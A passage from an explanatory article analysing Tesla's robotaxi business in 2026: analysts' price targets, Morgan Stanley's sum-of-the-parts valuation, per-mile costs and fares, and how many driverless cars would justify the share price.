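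These results also came too late to explain the decision to expand. When Tesla took the monitors out of its Austin cars in August, its driverless cars had driven less than a million miles, too few for any public record to show that they were safe. Tesla must have relied on information that it doesn't publish, such as how often monitors had to step in or how the software handled situations recorded by customers' cars. Most plausibly, Tesla kept the fleet small in July because it didn't yet trust the software with more cars, and by late August it did. Whether that trust was justified, or would have been a few months earlier, depends on the rate of interventions before and after the change, which Tesla has never released.

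## What did JPMorgan and other analysts say the robotaxi business was worth?

In October 2026 Morgan Stanley valued Tesla's robotaxi business at $123 a share, or roughly $400 billion to $460 billion depending on the share count. JPMorgan forecast that the business would bring in about $320 billion a year by 2035, more than three times Tesla's total revenue in 2025. Despite these estimates, neither bank recommended buying Tesla's shares.

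### How JPMorgan changed its mind

JPMorgan had long been pessimistic about Tesla's shares. In July 2025, a few weeks after the Austin launch, its analysts tried the Robotaxi service and called it "solid" and consistently safe, according to GuruFocus' *Tesla Draws Optimism From JPMorgan on Robotaxi Debut*. The bank still rated the shares a sell that month, with a price target of $115, about 65% below the share price.

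The analysts thought Tesla's valuation was unjustified compared with the rest of the "Magnificent Seven", a group of giant American technology companies. A few smooth rides couldn't show that it was justified, especially with a Tesla employee in the car. But the analysts' $115 price target proved far too low. Five months later the shares closed at more than four times the target, and even at their July 2026 low they traded at more than two and a half times the target.

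Rajat Gupta took over JPMorgan's coverage of Tesla in May 2026. On 5 June he upgraded the shares from underweight, the bank's term for a sell, to neutral and raised the price target from $145 to $475, according to Claims Journal's *JP Morgan Upgrades Tesla to ‘Neutral’, Sees Robotics Driving Long-Term Growth* (2026). Across all of Tesla's shares, the $330 increase amounts to more than $1 trillion.

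The target jumped mostly because the new analyst, Gupta, gave far more weight to businesses that barely existed yet. He argued that Tesla's value depended increasingly on self-driving and robotics and less on its near-term earnings. He also thought investors underestimated the advantage Tesla has from making so much of its own hardware and software. Tesla's fleet doesn't explain the jump, since the number of driverless cars was falling at the time.

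| Date | Rating | Target | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2025 | Sell | $115 | Weeks after the Austin launch |
| 5 June 2026 | Neutral | $475 | Gupta's upgrade |
| 2 July 2026 | Neutral | $475 | Second-quarter deliveries |
| 7 July 2026 | Neutral | $475 | Possible combination with SpaceX |
| August 2026 | Neutral | $445 | Visit to the Fremont factory |
| 4 September 2026 | Neutral | $445 | Cybercab launch |
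| 28 September 2026 | Neutral | $415 | Lower sales expectations |
| 16 November 2026 | Neutral | $430 | New comment by Gupta |
| 7 December 2026 | Neutral | $430 | Faster robotaxi expansion |

Most of the later entries come from short notices by the news agency dpa-AFX. *JPMORGAN stuft Tesla auf 'Neutral'* (2026) reports that Gupta repeated his rating and target after Tesla released its delivery figures. He did so again five days later in a comment on combining Tesla with SpaceX, according to dpa-AFX's notice of 7 July.

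By August JPMorgan was repeating Tesla's explanation that it was holding back Model Ys on purpose. 许 reported that the bank's analysts also judged Robotaxi and Optimus to be progressing roughly on management's timetable. Unless they meant only the latest timetable, that judgment was generous, because Tesla had missed most of its dated forecasts for Robotaxi.

Gupta left his target unchanged after the Cybercab's launch in September (dpa-AFX, 4 September). Three weeks later he cut it by $30 after lowering his sales expectations (dpa-AFX, 28 September). The target was back up to $430 by 16 November (dpa-AFX, 16 November) and stayed there in December, when Gupta wrote that robotaxis were spreading faster (dpa-AFX, 7 December).

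### Neutral does not mean buy

At JPMorgan, a neutral rating means that the analyst expects a share to do about as well as the others he covers. When Gupta upgraded Tesla to neutral in June, he stopped advising investors to avoid the shares but did not recommend buying them, even though the price target more than tripled the same day.

The August report rated Tesla's shares neutral, even though its $445 target was 31% above the $339.30 they cost when it came out. Risk could explain this, since an analyst can expect a large gain on average and still think it isn't worth the chance of a large loss. Gupta had warned in June that Tesla might struggle to get regulators' approval, prove that its technology was safe and expand its new businesses.

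Other analysts were split. Of 54 analysts in June, 24 rated the shares a buy or better, 23 a hold and 7 a sell, according to LSEG data published by Claims Journal. In October, 21 analysts rated them a hold, according to *Tesla Reports With 21 Analysts on Hold* (Jadeja, 2026).

### What JPMorgan expected by 2030

In June, Gupta forecast that Tesla's revenue would grow from about $95 billion in 2025 to roughly $203 billion in 2030. Nearly half the increase would come from services and newer businesses connected with autonomy and robotics. Profit would rise from roughly $1.95 a share in 2026 to about $7.50 in 2030, possibly growing faster after 2028.

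For this to happen, Tesla has to become much more profitable as well as bigger. Earning $7.50 a share on $203 billion of revenue means 12 to 14 cents of profit per dollar of sales, depending on the share count. In the second quarter of 2026, Tesla's adjusted profit was about 4 cents per dollar.

Other analysts expected little progress in the meantime. By mid-October their average profit forecast was $1.73 a share for 2026, $2.00 for 2027 and $2.56 for 2028, according to *大摩：Robotaxi贡献特斯拉(TSLA.US)目标价120美元/股 Roadster凸显与SpaceX技术协同潜力* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. If that average and Gupta's 2030 number are both right, profit per share has to almost triple between 2028 and 2030.

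Even a profit of $7.50 a share in 2030 doesn't by itself support a price of $475, which is 63 times that profit. For someone who buys at $475 in 2027 to earn 10% a year, the shares would have to cost about $632 by 2030, or 84 times that year's profit. Buyers would pay that much only if they expected profits to keep growing very quickly, so most of the value in JPMorgan's target must come from profits in the 2030s.

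### Why a $3.9 trillion market isn't a value for Tesla

Gupta based his valuation on five connected markets: cars, energy storage, robotaxis, humanoid robots and infrastructure licensing. He estimated their combined addressable market at about $3.9 trillion by 2035, by far the largest number in the June note. That figure measures the potential sales of all companies in those markets, so comparing it with Tesla's market value of well over $1 trillion doesn't show that the shares are cheap.

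But the $3.9 trillion is a year's sales for all the companies in those markets, not profit for Tesla. If Tesla won a tenth of those sales and kept 10% of its share as profit (both numbers are invented), it would earn $39 billion in 2035. At 25 times that profit, the company would be worth $975 billion in 2035, or about $410 billion today if discounted at 10% a year over nine years. That is far less than Tesla's market value in 2026. With a fifth of the market and a 20% profit margin, the result would be four times as large, about $1.65 trillion. So with the same addressable market, Tesla could be much too expensive or about fairly priced, depending on its market share and profit margin.

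In early July 2026, Morgan Stanley wrote that robotaxis worldwide were on track to become a $1 trillion market by 2040, as Chen (2026) reported in *China’s lower tech costs poised to accelerate global robotaxi market*. That figure is presumably the whole industry's annual sales, including those of Waymo and the Chinese companies Baidu, Xpeng and WeRide, so it can't be compared with Tesla's market value.

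A bigger market might not benefit Tesla. Morgan Stanley expected falling manufacturing costs in China to speed up the industry's growth, and thought robotaxi services could cover their vehicles' operating costs by 2028 and run on a commercial scale by 2030. But cheap Chinese hardware would also help Tesla's competitors, at least in countries that allow it. More competition usually lowers fares, so the gains could go to passengers instead of shareholders.

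### Who would own the cars?

For years Tesla told customers they could earn money by lending their cars to a shared taxi network. In September, Gupta forecast that robotaxis would bring in about $320 billion by 2035, with about $314 billion coming from cars that Tesla owned and operated and only about $5 billion from customers' cars, according to *The Tesla Network Is Dead* (Duprey, 2026).

This matters because the two businesses are worth different amounts for the same fares. If a customer owns the car, Tesla collects a commission, perhaps a quarter of the fare, and the customer pays for the car, its cleaning and its repairs. If Tesla owns the car, it collects the whole fare but pays those costs itself, and it needs a lot of money to buy the fleet before it can carry passengers. As Duprey points out, the second kind of business is closer to a bigger Waymo than to a software company. The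 high profit margins of a software business may therefore not apply to Gupta's $320 billion.

Duprey's headline goes too far in calling the network dead. Musk did say in July that Tesla expected to be "vertically integrated with Robotaxi as we are in the rest of our business". But in October Tesla said it might let some private owners add their cars to the driverless network as early as the second quarter of 2027, according to 金融界's *大摩看好特斯拉(TSLA.US)自动驾驶业务加速扩张 上调目标价至410美元* (2026). The plan depended on the software and Tesla's fleet management systems. Gupta's forecast allows for such a network, though a very small one.

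The $320 billion figure is extremely ambitious. It is half of Miller's $640 billion projection for all taxi and ride-hailing fares worldwide in 2032. It is also nearly a third of the global robotaxi market that Morgan Stanley forecasts for 2040, and Tesla would have to reach $320 billion by 2035.

It also implies very fast growth after 2030. In Gupta's June model, the newer businesses and services add at most about $54 billion to Tesla's yearly revenue by 2030. Even if robotaxis provided all of that, their revenue would have to grow sixfold over the next five years, or about 43% a year. Some of the $54 billion would surely come from FSD subscriptions and Optimus, so robotaxi revenue would have to grow even faster. Gupta may have changed the model between June and September, however. Duprey treats the forecast more as a scenario than as an expected result, which seems right.

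### What Morgan Stanley paid for

Morgan Stanley's sum-of-the-parts valuation shows more clearly what a buyer would be paying for. On 22 October, the day after Tesla's third-quarter results, the bank raised its price target from $400 to $410 and kept its hold rating. 金融界 reported the new values, and its 16 October report gave the old ones.

| Business | Value per share, 16 October | Value per share, 22 October | Share of the $410 target |
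|---|---|---|---|
| FSD and other network services | $145 | $147 | 36% |
| Robotaxis | $120 | $123 | 30% |
| Humanoid robots | $56 | $55 | 13% |
| Cars | $44 | $45 | 11% |
| Energy | $35 | $40 | 10% |

Cars and energy, the two businesses for which Tesla reports results, make up only $85 of Morgan Stanley's $410. That helps explain how JPMorgan could still have had a target of $145 at the start of June. A price of $145 would cover Morgan Stanley's $85 for cars and energy and leave $60 for everything else, so a pessimist could arrive at it without expecting Tesla's existing businesses to collapse.

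The robotaxi part assumes that Tesla's taxi network will have about 5 million vehicles by 2040 and earn about $1.33 a mile. Robotaxi Tracker's generous count for early December 2026 was about 1,300 vehicles, so the fleet would have to double almost 12 times in 14 years.

Tesla's self-driving software accounts for more of the target than the $123, because the largest part, $147, is for services that Tesla sells to car owners, mainly FSD. Morgan Stanley assumed that 80% of users would subscribe to these services by 2040 and pay an average of $240 a month. In the third quarter of 2026, Tesla had just over 1.7 million paying FSD users and, according to 许, charged them about $99 a month. About half of Tesla's owners had never tried FSD.

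More than 75% of the new cars that Tesla delivered in North America in the third quarter came with a paid FSD subscription, up from 55% in the second. That supports this part of the forecast, but it doesn't show that buyers who subscribe at $99 would pay $240. People would probably pay much more for software that let them sleep in the car than for software they had to supervise. If so, the FSD and robotaxi parts, which together make up two-thirds of the target, both depend on Tesla making software that needs no supervision. Failing at that could damage both, so spreading the value over several businesses gives less protection than it seems to.

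Morgan Stanley gave the robots a 50% chance of success, so it would have valued a certain success at about $110 a share. 金融界 mentions no similar discount for the taxis, but the bank may have included the risk in other ways, such as a higher discount rate or a smaller fleet. If it didn't, the $120 assumes that the robotaxi business succeeds, and a 50% chance of success would have cut it to $60.

The choice of discount rate matters nearly as much over such a long period. Suppose, for simplicity, that the whole $123 comes from money Tesla receives in 2040, discounted at 10% a year. At 8% it would be worth about $159, and at 12% about $96. Analysts could therefore agree on how many taxis there will be and what they will charge, and still reach different values.

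### A bigger fleet, but hardly a bigger target

The fleet's rapid growth in the autumn had little effect on Morgan Stanley's valuation. The bank estimated that Tesla's weekly driverless mileage had grown more than twelvefold since early July, and called this an important turning point for the business, but it raised the value of the robotaxi part by only $3. Energy added $5, half of the total increase, even though the bank warned that tariff refunds and warranty adjustments had inflated that quarter's energy margins.

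This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because a bank that already expects rapid growth has little reason to raise its target when that growth happens. Morgan Stanley had long assumed that Tesla would go from almost no taxis to millions, and its target was $425 in January, when the first driverless rides were only starting. In July it expected 1,000 Tesla robotaxis on the road by the end of the year, according to 新浪网's *摩根士丹利：2026年底，特斯拉将有1000辆自动驾驶出租车上路* (2026). That was a bold forecast given how few driverless cars were in service at the time, but it may have been close to right.

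The bigger danger for shareholders is a delay. At a 10% discount rate, earning the same robotaxi profits two years later would reduce the $123 to about $102. That $21 loss is seven times the $3 the bank added in October.

Morgan Stanley kept its hold rating because of the cost of research and factories, and because it doubted whether Tesla could turn its new technology into profit. Tesla's managers had told investors in October that software was still the main limit on Robotaxi's growth, and that regulation might matter more later.

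### How other analysts compared

The latest price targets from five banks and brokers are close to one another and to Morningstar's fair value estimate. The last column of the table compares them with Tesla's closing price of about $411 on 4 December, before the merger with SpaceX fell through.

| Firm | Latest date in 2026 | Rating | Target or fair value | What the firm assumed or stressed | Compared with $411 |
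|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBC | 7 December | Outperform | $480 | Kept its target after the merger talks ended | 17% higher |
| Morningstar | 6 November | Three stars (29 October) | $475 | More FSD subscribers, lower capital spending | 16% higher |
| Jefferies | 7 December | Hold | $435 | Discussed a merger with SpaceX | 6% higher |
| JPMorgan | 7 December | Neutral | $430 | About $320 billion of robotaxi revenue by 2035 | 5% higher |
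| UBS | 24 November | Neutral | $430 | Base case running to 2040 | 5% higher |
| Morgan Stanley | 22 October | Hold | $410 | 5 million robotaxis by 2040, 30% of the target | About the same |

RBC, a Canadian bank, was the only one of the five banks and brokers to recommend the shares. It kept its rating and its $480 target after the talks with SpaceX ended, according to *RBC stuft Tesla auf 'Outperform'* (2026), so its case for Tesla presumably didn't depend on the merger.

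Jefferies raised its target by much more, from $375 to $435, according to *JEFFERIES stuft Tesla auf 'Hold'* (2026). Its note discussed the merger, so some of the $60 increase may have nothing to do with robotaxis. UBS raised its target by just $5, according to *UBS stuft Tesla auf 'Neutral'* (2026).

Seth Goldstein at Morningstar raised his fair value estimate from $450 to $475 in October because he expected more drivers to pay for FSD and Tesla to spend less on factories and equipment over the next few years, according to Morningstar. He said the expansion of Robotaxi could soon lift the shares, but it wasn't one of his reasons for the increase. He kept the estimate the same when Tesla announced in November that it would stop making the Cybertruck pickup in favour of the Cybercab (Goldstein, 2026, *Tesla*).

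Morgan Stanley was less impressed by the lower spending. Tesla had cut its planned 2026 spending from more than $25 billion to about $20 billion, but the bank expected $27.5 billion in 2027 and thought that Terafab, Tesla's chip venture with SpaceX, could eventually cost more than $100 billion. It forecast that Tesla would spend $12.6 billion more than it brought in over 2026 and 2027. Tesla can afford that, since it had $45.5 billion in cash and investments at the end of September (Goldstein, 2026, *After Earnings, We Raise Our Tesla Stock Fair Value Estimate*). The analysts disagree about how much will be left for shareholders, and when.

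Morningstar's star ratings also depend heavily on the day's share price. On 22 October, Goldstein considered Tesla undervalued, with four stars out of five, because the shares were trading more than 20% below his estimate. A week later the price had risen and the shares had three stars, which means fairly valued, although his estimate hadn't changed. He gave Tesla an uncertainty rating of "Very High" both times.

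Analysts set similar price targets despite making different assumptions about robotaxis. The highest target is only 17% above the lowest, while changing the discount rate by two percentage points can change the present value of a business in 2040 by more than that. Such different assumptions would normally produce a much wider range. The analysts may be considering the share price and each other's targets when they choose their assumptions, though the numbers alone aren't enough to prove it. JPMorgan's old target of $145 was far from the others because it gave little weight to the new businesses.

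### Doubters and interested parties

In July, Barclays' analysts wanted more evidence of progress, and Colin Langan of Wells Fargo asked why the fleet was so small. The fleet's growth since August partly addresses Langan's question, but it doesn't show that millions of taxis would make money, which the valuations assume.

ARK is the most optimistic. It estimates that the world's robotaxi platforms will be worth more than $30 trillion by 2030, about 65 to 75 times Morgan Stanley's valuation of Tesla's robotaxi business. The two figures aren't directly comparable because ARK's covers every company, but Tesla would need only a small share of $30 trillion to be worth far more than it was in 2026. ARK manages funds that have long held Tesla shares, so it benefits if other investors adopt its view.

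Investment banks can have an interest in a company without owning its shares, because they earn fees when companies borrow money, sell shares or merge. In 2026 Tesla was arranging to borrow up to $30 billion and negotiating with SpaceX. American rules require banks to keep their analysts separate from the staff who arrange such deals, and to disclose conflicts of interest in their research. Goldstein owned no Tesla shares, according to Morningstar, but his estimate was among the highest of the six, so a financial interest isn't needed to explain optimism about Tesla.

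## How many robotaxis would justify the share price?

On fairly generous assumptions, Tesla would need three to four million driverless taxis by 2035 to justify its late July 2026 share price. That is roughly 100,000 times the 30 or so driverless cars that were carrying passengers for it that month, and about 20,000 times the 175 vehicles it had registered in Texas. This estimate comes from a short calculation that works backwards from the share price, and it changes a lot with the inputs.

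### From the share price to a yearly profit

The Nightly's *Shares at Tesla fall after Elon Musk shovelled money into research* (2026) reports a price of $363.98 in after-hours trading on 22 July, 2.7% below that day's close, which was therefore about $374. Tesla's second-quarter accounts give a diluted share count of 3.54 billion, which includes shares it may have to issue later, for example to employees with stock options. The diluted count is the best one to use here because whoever receives those shares would also have a claim on future profits. At the closing price, it gives a market value of $1.32 trillion.

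The next step is to subtract the value of Tesla's existing businesses. Morgan Stanley's $85 a share for cars and energy comes to about $300 billion. Dolphin Research (2026) gave a higher figure. Its January base case valued Tesla at $1.3 trillion, with $776 billion for FSD, Robotaxi and Optimus and about $524 billion for cars and energy storage. Neither estimate dates from July, but subtracting one or the other leaves between $800 billion and $1.02 trillion for everything else. The calculation below uses $900 billion.

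Part of the $900 billion is for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Morgan Stanley valued humanoid robots at $55 a share, or about $195 billion. Alexander Potter of the investment bank Piper Sandler allowed about $100 a share, or $354 billion, for Optimus and for selling AI computing, according to Guessing Headlights' *Is Tesla Giving Away Its Robot Business for Free?* The simplest starting point is to suppose that robotaxis have to justify the whole $900 billion, which is also the low end of what Dolphin Research thought Robotaxi could be worth if things went very well.

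Investors who pay $900 billion today and want 10% a year need the business to be worth much more by 2035:

$900 billion × 1.1⁹ ≈ $2.12 trillion

If buyers in 2035 pay 25 times yearly earnings, the business must by then earn:

$2.12 trillion ÷ 25 ≈ $85 billion a year

Tesla earned about $3.8 billion in the four quarters to June 2026, so robotaxis alone would have to earn 22 times as much. The multiple of 25 is an assumption. It accounts for all profits after 2035 and suits a company that investors still expect to grow at a decent rate. The calculation also ignores what Tesla must spend on the fleet before 2035, so the result is somewhat too low.

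### From the profit to a number of cars

Suppose, for illustration, that each car drives 50,000 paid miles a year and makes $0.60 per paid mile after all costs. That is $30,000 a year, or $23,700 after the 21% US federal corporate tax. Dividing $85 billion by $23,700 gives about 3.6 million cars.

| Change to one input | Cars required in 2035 |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 million |
| Profit of $0.30 a paid mile instead of $0.60 | 7.2 million |
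| Discount rate of 15% instead of 10% | 5.3 million |
| Discount rate of 8% | 3.0 million |
| Earnings multiple of 15 instead of 25 | 6.0 million |
| Earnings multiple of 40 | 2.2 million |
| Same value reached in 2037 instead of 2035 | 4.3 million |
| Even odds of success, and nothing if it fails | 7.2 million |
| $55 a share subtracted for humanoid robots | 2.8 million |
| $100 a share subtracted for humanoid robots and AI computing | 2.2 million |
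| Share price of 29 July instead of 22 July | 2.5 million |

The last row shows the effect of July's fall in the share price. In one week, the number of robotaxis needed to justify the price fell by about a million, although Tesla's actual robotaxi operations had barely changed.

Some of these inputs tend to move together. An investor who wants 15% a year because the venture is risky would probably also expect buyers in 2035 to pay less than 25 times earnings. With a 15% annual return and a price of 15 times earnings, Tesla would need 8.9 million cars.

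A much smaller fleet could also justify the share price. If Morgan Stanley's valuation of the rest of Tesla is right, including $147 a share for FSD and other services, Robotaxi has to account for only $87 of the $374 share price, which would take about 1.2 million cars. But this assumes that the same software succeeds both as FSD and in the robotaxis.

### What a mile costs

Tesla told JPMorgan that a Model Y or Model 3 costs $0.60 to $0.70 a mile over its lifetime in private use, according to 许. The same car would cost $0.50 to $0.60 a mile as a robotaxi, because it would drive four to five times as much. Tesla's long-term goal is about $0.30 a mile with vehicles designed as taxis. Musk promised $0.20 when he presented the Cybercab in 2024.

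The Cybercab's design keeps some costs low. It has a single motor, weighs about 1.4 tonnes and goes 293 miles on a 47.6 kWh battery, according to *无方向盘的特斯拉 Cybercab，开进真实世界* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Waymo's cars average about 186 miles a day, so a Cybercab doing the same work could run on roughly one charge a day. Musk also wanted the car to cost less than $30,000.

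But the car and its electricity are a small part of the cost. 虎嗅网 cites estimates by Dolphin Research and JPMorgan of $0.20 to $0.35 a mile for insurance and $0.15 for cleaning and upkeep at depots. Together these come to at least $0.35, more than both Musk's target for the full cost and Tesla's $0.30 goal. The same article puts the full cost at $0.49 to $0.90 a mile, though it also mentions bank estimates of $0.37 to $0.60.

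Adding up the parts gives a similar range:

| Cost | Per mile driven | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The car | $0.10 | $30,000 spread over an assumed 300,000 miles |
| Electricity | $0.02 | Battery size and range, at an assumed $0.15 per kWh |
| Insurance | $0.20–0.35 | Estimates in 虎嗅网 |
| Cleaning and upkeep | $0.15 | Estimate in 虎嗅网 |
| Remote staff | $0.05–0.24 | Invented example |
| Total | $0.52–0.86 | |

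The example assumes that a remote attendant costs $25 an hour and that the cars are on duty 18 hours a day and drive as far each day as Waymo's. Attendants then add about $0.05 a mile if each looks after 50 cars, or $0.24 if each looks after only 10, which is more than Musk's target for the entire cost per mile.

Insurance costs also depend on the software, because a fleet with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers should eventually cost much less to insure. If Tesla's cars each drove as many miles as Waymo's, cutting the cost from $0.35 to $0.20 a mile would save Tesla about $10,000 per car per year.

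### What a mile earns

Tesla told JPMorgan that ride-hailing companies charge about $2.50 to $3.00 a mile. Bank of America found that Tesla's fares were 21% lower in San Francisco, Benzinga reported, which suggests that Tesla charged around $2.00 to $2.40 a mile. This estimate is rough because fares per mile vary with trip length and city.

Tesla earns nothing while a car drives to its next passenger or back to the depot. Such empty miles made up 41% to 48% of Waymo's driving in California between April and September. Each car's yearly profit is therefore:

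miles driven × (fare × share of miles with a rider − cost per mile) × (1 − tax rate)

Waymo's average of 1,300 miles a week per car comes to 67,600 miles a year. If the car is empty for 45% of those miles, about 37,000 are paid, a quarter fewer than in the first example. At a fare of $2.00 a mile, the car takes in about $74,000 a year. At $0.60 for every mile driven, it costs about $41,000 to run. That leaves $33,800, or $26,700 after tax, so Tesla would need 3.2 million cars to earn $85 billion a year.

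The result is close to the 3.6 million in the first example because the higher profit per paid mile makes up for the smaller number of paid miles. But other fares and costs change it enormously:

| Fare per paid mile | Cost of $0.30 per mile driven | Cost of $0.60 | Cost of $0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 2.0 million cars | 3.2 million cars | 7.9 million cars |
| $1.43 | 3.3 million cars | 8.5 million cars | Loss |
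| $1.00 | 6.4 million cars | Loss | Loss |

In three of the nine cases, no fleet is large enough, because every extra car would lose money.

The middle row uses 虎嗅网's estimate that a mile costs Waymo $1.43. The same article gives $1.71 for ordinary ride-hailing. If the Waymo estimate is right, Waymo could cut its fares to about $1.43 a mile to keep its customers, and Tesla would have to follow. Waymo's costs are also likely to fall as its sensors get cheaper. Tesla can best protect itself by getting its cost per mile well below $0.60.

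Today's fares probably wouldn't last. With fares of $2.00 a mile and costs of $0.60 a mile, Tesla would keep 36 cents of every dollar in fares after tax. That is an exceptionally high margin for a transport business, and it would give other companies good reason to charge less.

Very low fares make the share price harder to justify, though optimists often cite them as the reason the market will grow so much. Tasha Keeney of ARK thinks a fare of $0.25 a mile is possible. At that fare, with 45% of miles empty, Tesla would take in less than $0.14 for each mile driven and lose money even at Musk's cost figure of $0.20. With no empty miles, it would make $0.05 a mile before tax and need about 32 million cars to justify the share price.

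### Would there be enough passengers?

In the $2.00 example, the 3.2 million cars would collect about $236 billion a year in fares. That is less than the $320 billion JPMorgan forecast for 2035, but nearly as much as the world spent on taxis and ride-hailing in 2023, by Miller's figures.

The cars would carry passengers about 118 billion miles a year. According to Juurikas, Tesla's paid rides covered about 2.4 million miles in the service's first year, up to the end of June 2026. The required fleet would cover that distance in about 11 minutes.

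Tesla also hopes to attract people who don't take taxis now. Its managers told JPMorgan that ride-hailing makes up only a low single-digit percentage of all travel, and that cheap robotaxis could compete for much of the rest. That is plausible, so the number of robotaxis in 2035 could exceed the number of taxis on the road today. But many ride-hailing drivers work part-time in their own cars, so one robotaxi running all day could replace several of those cars.

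But people who own a car have already paid for it, so they compare a taxi fare with the cost of fuel and parking. At $2.00 a mile, few commuters would give up driving. Tesla would probably have to charge much less to attract them, and it would then need one of the larger fleets in the table.

### Could Tesla build them?

Tesla's Texas factory had a reported capacity of more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year in both July and October. Tesla warns that installed capacity is not the same as the current production rate. At full capacity, the factory would build about 2,400 Cybercabs a week, but Tesla had registered only 1,107 in Texas by late November. Others may have been waiting at the factory or in other states, but output was almost certainly far below capacity.

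A car that lasts 300,000 miles and drives as much as Waymo's wears out in less than four and a half years. At 125,000 cars a year, the fleet would stop growing at about 555,000, because every new car would replace a worn-out one. To keep 3.2 million on the road, Tesla would have to build more than 700,000 replacements a year.

That is a lot of taxis, but a carmaker of Tesla's size might be able to build them. The capacities that 苏 lists for Tesla's passenger cars add up to about 2.5 million a year, while JPMorgan expected deliveries of about 1.8 million in 2026. Tesla also has a long-term goal of making 2 million Cybercabs a year at several factories, according to 虎嗅网. If it reached even half that rate in the early 2030s, it could have enough cars by 2035.

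In July Tesla named battery pack supply as the main short-term limit on increasing vehicle production. It was expanding production of its own 4680 battery cells, partly for the Cybercab. The company also has to choose between selling cars and keeping them for its own fleet, and a car it keeps brings in no money up front.

The cost of the fleet is manageable too. At $30,000 each, 3.2 million cars would cost about $95 billion, spread over several years. Tesla had less than half of that in cash and investments in 2026, but if each car earned $26,700 a year after tax, those earnings would soon pay for most of the expansion. If each earned only $5,000, Tesla would have to borrow heavily or sell new shares, which would leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the profits.

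### The million robotaxis in Musk's pay plan

Besides the million robotaxis, Musk's pay package has a target of 10 million active FSD subscriptions, as Kothari reports. Reaching the robotaxi target wouldn't by itself justify July's share price.

If each robotaxi earned $23,700 a year, a million would earn $23.7 billion. At 25 times earnings, the business would be worth about $590 billion. If Tesla reached a million robotaxis in 2035, the present value in July 2026 would be $251 billion, which is about $71 a share, or 28% of the $900 billion. Reaching a million in 2031 instead would raise the present value to about $368 billion, if investors still paid 25 times earnings.

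Investors who paid $374 a share were therefore counting on a fleet much larger than the target, more profit from each car, or other businesses such as FSD and Optimus.

### Subscriptions instead of taxis

FSD subscriptions don't require new cars, cleaners or depots, so Tesla could keep much more of each dollar of revenue than it would from robotaxis. If 70% of subscription revenue were profit before tax (an invented figure), a subscriber paying $99 a month would generate about $660 a year in after-tax profit. Tesla would need 36 such subscribers to match one robotaxi earning $23,700 a year.

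Tesla reported 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September, 67% more than a year earlier, according to 苏. If that growth continued, the total would pass 10 million in about three and a half years. For the pay plan, though, Tesla also counts customers who bought FSD outright as subscribers. In July they made up 55% of the nearly 1.5 million total, according to the transcript of the results call (Tesla, 2026). The other 670,000 or so were paying monthly, which at $99 would bring in roughly $800 million a year before costs.

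The share of FSD customers who pay monthly should grow, because Tesla has stopped selling FSD outright in most markets. If all 10 million customers in the pay plan paid $99 a month, they would add about $6.6 billion a year in profit, the same as 280,000 robotaxis would. At the $240 a month that Morgan Stanley assumes for 2040, they would add about $16 billion, the same as 670,000 robotaxis would. That $16 billion plus the profit from a million robotaxis would still be less than half of the $85 billion.

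Tesla would need about 129 million subscribers at $99 a month, or 53 million at $240, to earn the whole $85 billion this way, and it has delivered about 10 million cars in total.

Tesla could charge the higher price more easily for software that needs no supervision. Its managers said on the October results call that they expected to offer this to some customers from around the middle of 2027, according to *特斯拉利润暴跌4成！马斯克也坐不住了，连放七大招* (郭, 2026). That could attract many subscribers, but it might also take passengers from the robotaxis, since people whose own car can drive them home from a bar don't need a Robotaxi.

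### Licensing the software or selling the cars

Tesla could reach more drivers by licensing FSD to other carmakers, which would build cars with suitable cameras and computers and give Tesla part of what customers paid for the software. If Tesla received half of $99 a month, with the same 70% margin, each car would bring in about $330 a year after tax. Tesla would need about 258 million such cars to earn $85 billion. Licensing could add usefully to profits without much investment, but at these prices it couldn't replace a large taxi business.

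Selling Cybercabs to other taxi operators would be quicker. Musk said in October that outside customers might be able to buy them from the end of the year, 郭 reported. Tesla had been trying to attract fleet buyers since at least early September.

In *If a Tesla Cybercab fleet were profitable, Tesla wouldn't sell you one*, Lambert (2026) argues that Tesla would keep the cars if they made as much money as it suggests. He compares the offer to the one that he says bankrupted the leasing company MisterGreen. His argument isn't decisive, because Tesla could sensibly sell profitable cars if it lacked the money or local staff to run enough of them itself. Selling them would let it expand without paying for the whole fleet.

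But the objection is strong if each car earns as much as July's share price requires. A $30,000 car that earns $23,700 a year after tax pays for itself in about 15 months, and Tesla had about $45 billion in cash and investments at the end of September. If Tesla sold each car at a pre-tax profit of $6,000 (another invented figure), it would give up several years of much larger profits for a single payment. Selling Cybercabs makes more sense if Tesla also charges buyers a per-mile software fee, or if it expects each car to earn far less than $23,700.

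## Can it be reasonable to value a company so far ahead of what it has deployed?

It can be reasonable in principle. A company with no taxis could be worth a lot if investors had good reason to expect large profits from them later. Tesla's price in July 2026 is harder to defend because it left little room for failure. To justify that price on robotaxis alone, Tesla would have needed roughly an even chance of dominating a very profitable industry.

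### Paying for profits that don't exist yet

A company's present size doesn't limit its value. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University who publishes his valuations of well-known companies, makes this point about Nvidia in *Trillion Dollar Market Caps*. He recounts buying its shares in 2018 and holding them while its market value rose from less than $400 billion in 2021 to $5 trillion in 2025. Anyone who refused to pay for more than Nvidia's 2021 business would have missed that gain.

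By the time Nvidia was worth $5 trillion, it was keeping 53 cents of every dollar of sales as profit. When US Steel became the first billion-dollar company in 1901, it was worth less than 8 times its yearly profit, and General Motors was worth about 12 times its yearly profit when it passed $10 billion. Just before its shares fell in July 2026, Tesla was worth nearly 350 times its profit over the previous four quarters. Current profit supported very little of that price, though this doesn't prove the price was wrong.

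Famous successes are also a biased sample, because people remember Amazon and forget the companies that looked just as promising in 1999. In a July 2026 interview, which excessreturnspod summarised in *You Won't Pick the Next Amazon*, Damodaran said that the winners had not been obvious at the time. He thinks investors regret missing them and so overpay for whatever looks like the next one.

### How small can the chance of success be?

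An unlikely success can be worth paying for if it is big enough. A 1% chance of $100 billion is worth $1 billion on average, although the buyer will probably lose the whole investment. The table applies this reasoning to Tesla's robotaxi business, using invented chances and values.

| Outcome in 2035 | Chance | Value of the business | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla dominates | 15% | $4 trillion | $600 billion |
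| Tesla is one of several profitable operators | 35% | $800 billion | $280 billion |
| The business fails | 50% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Average | | | $880 billion |

Discounted at 10% a year for nine years, $880 billion is worth $373 billion today, or about $105 a share. Paying that price would be a fair bet, even with a 50% chance that the business ends up worthless. Moving one percentage point of probability from failure to dominance adds about $5 a share.

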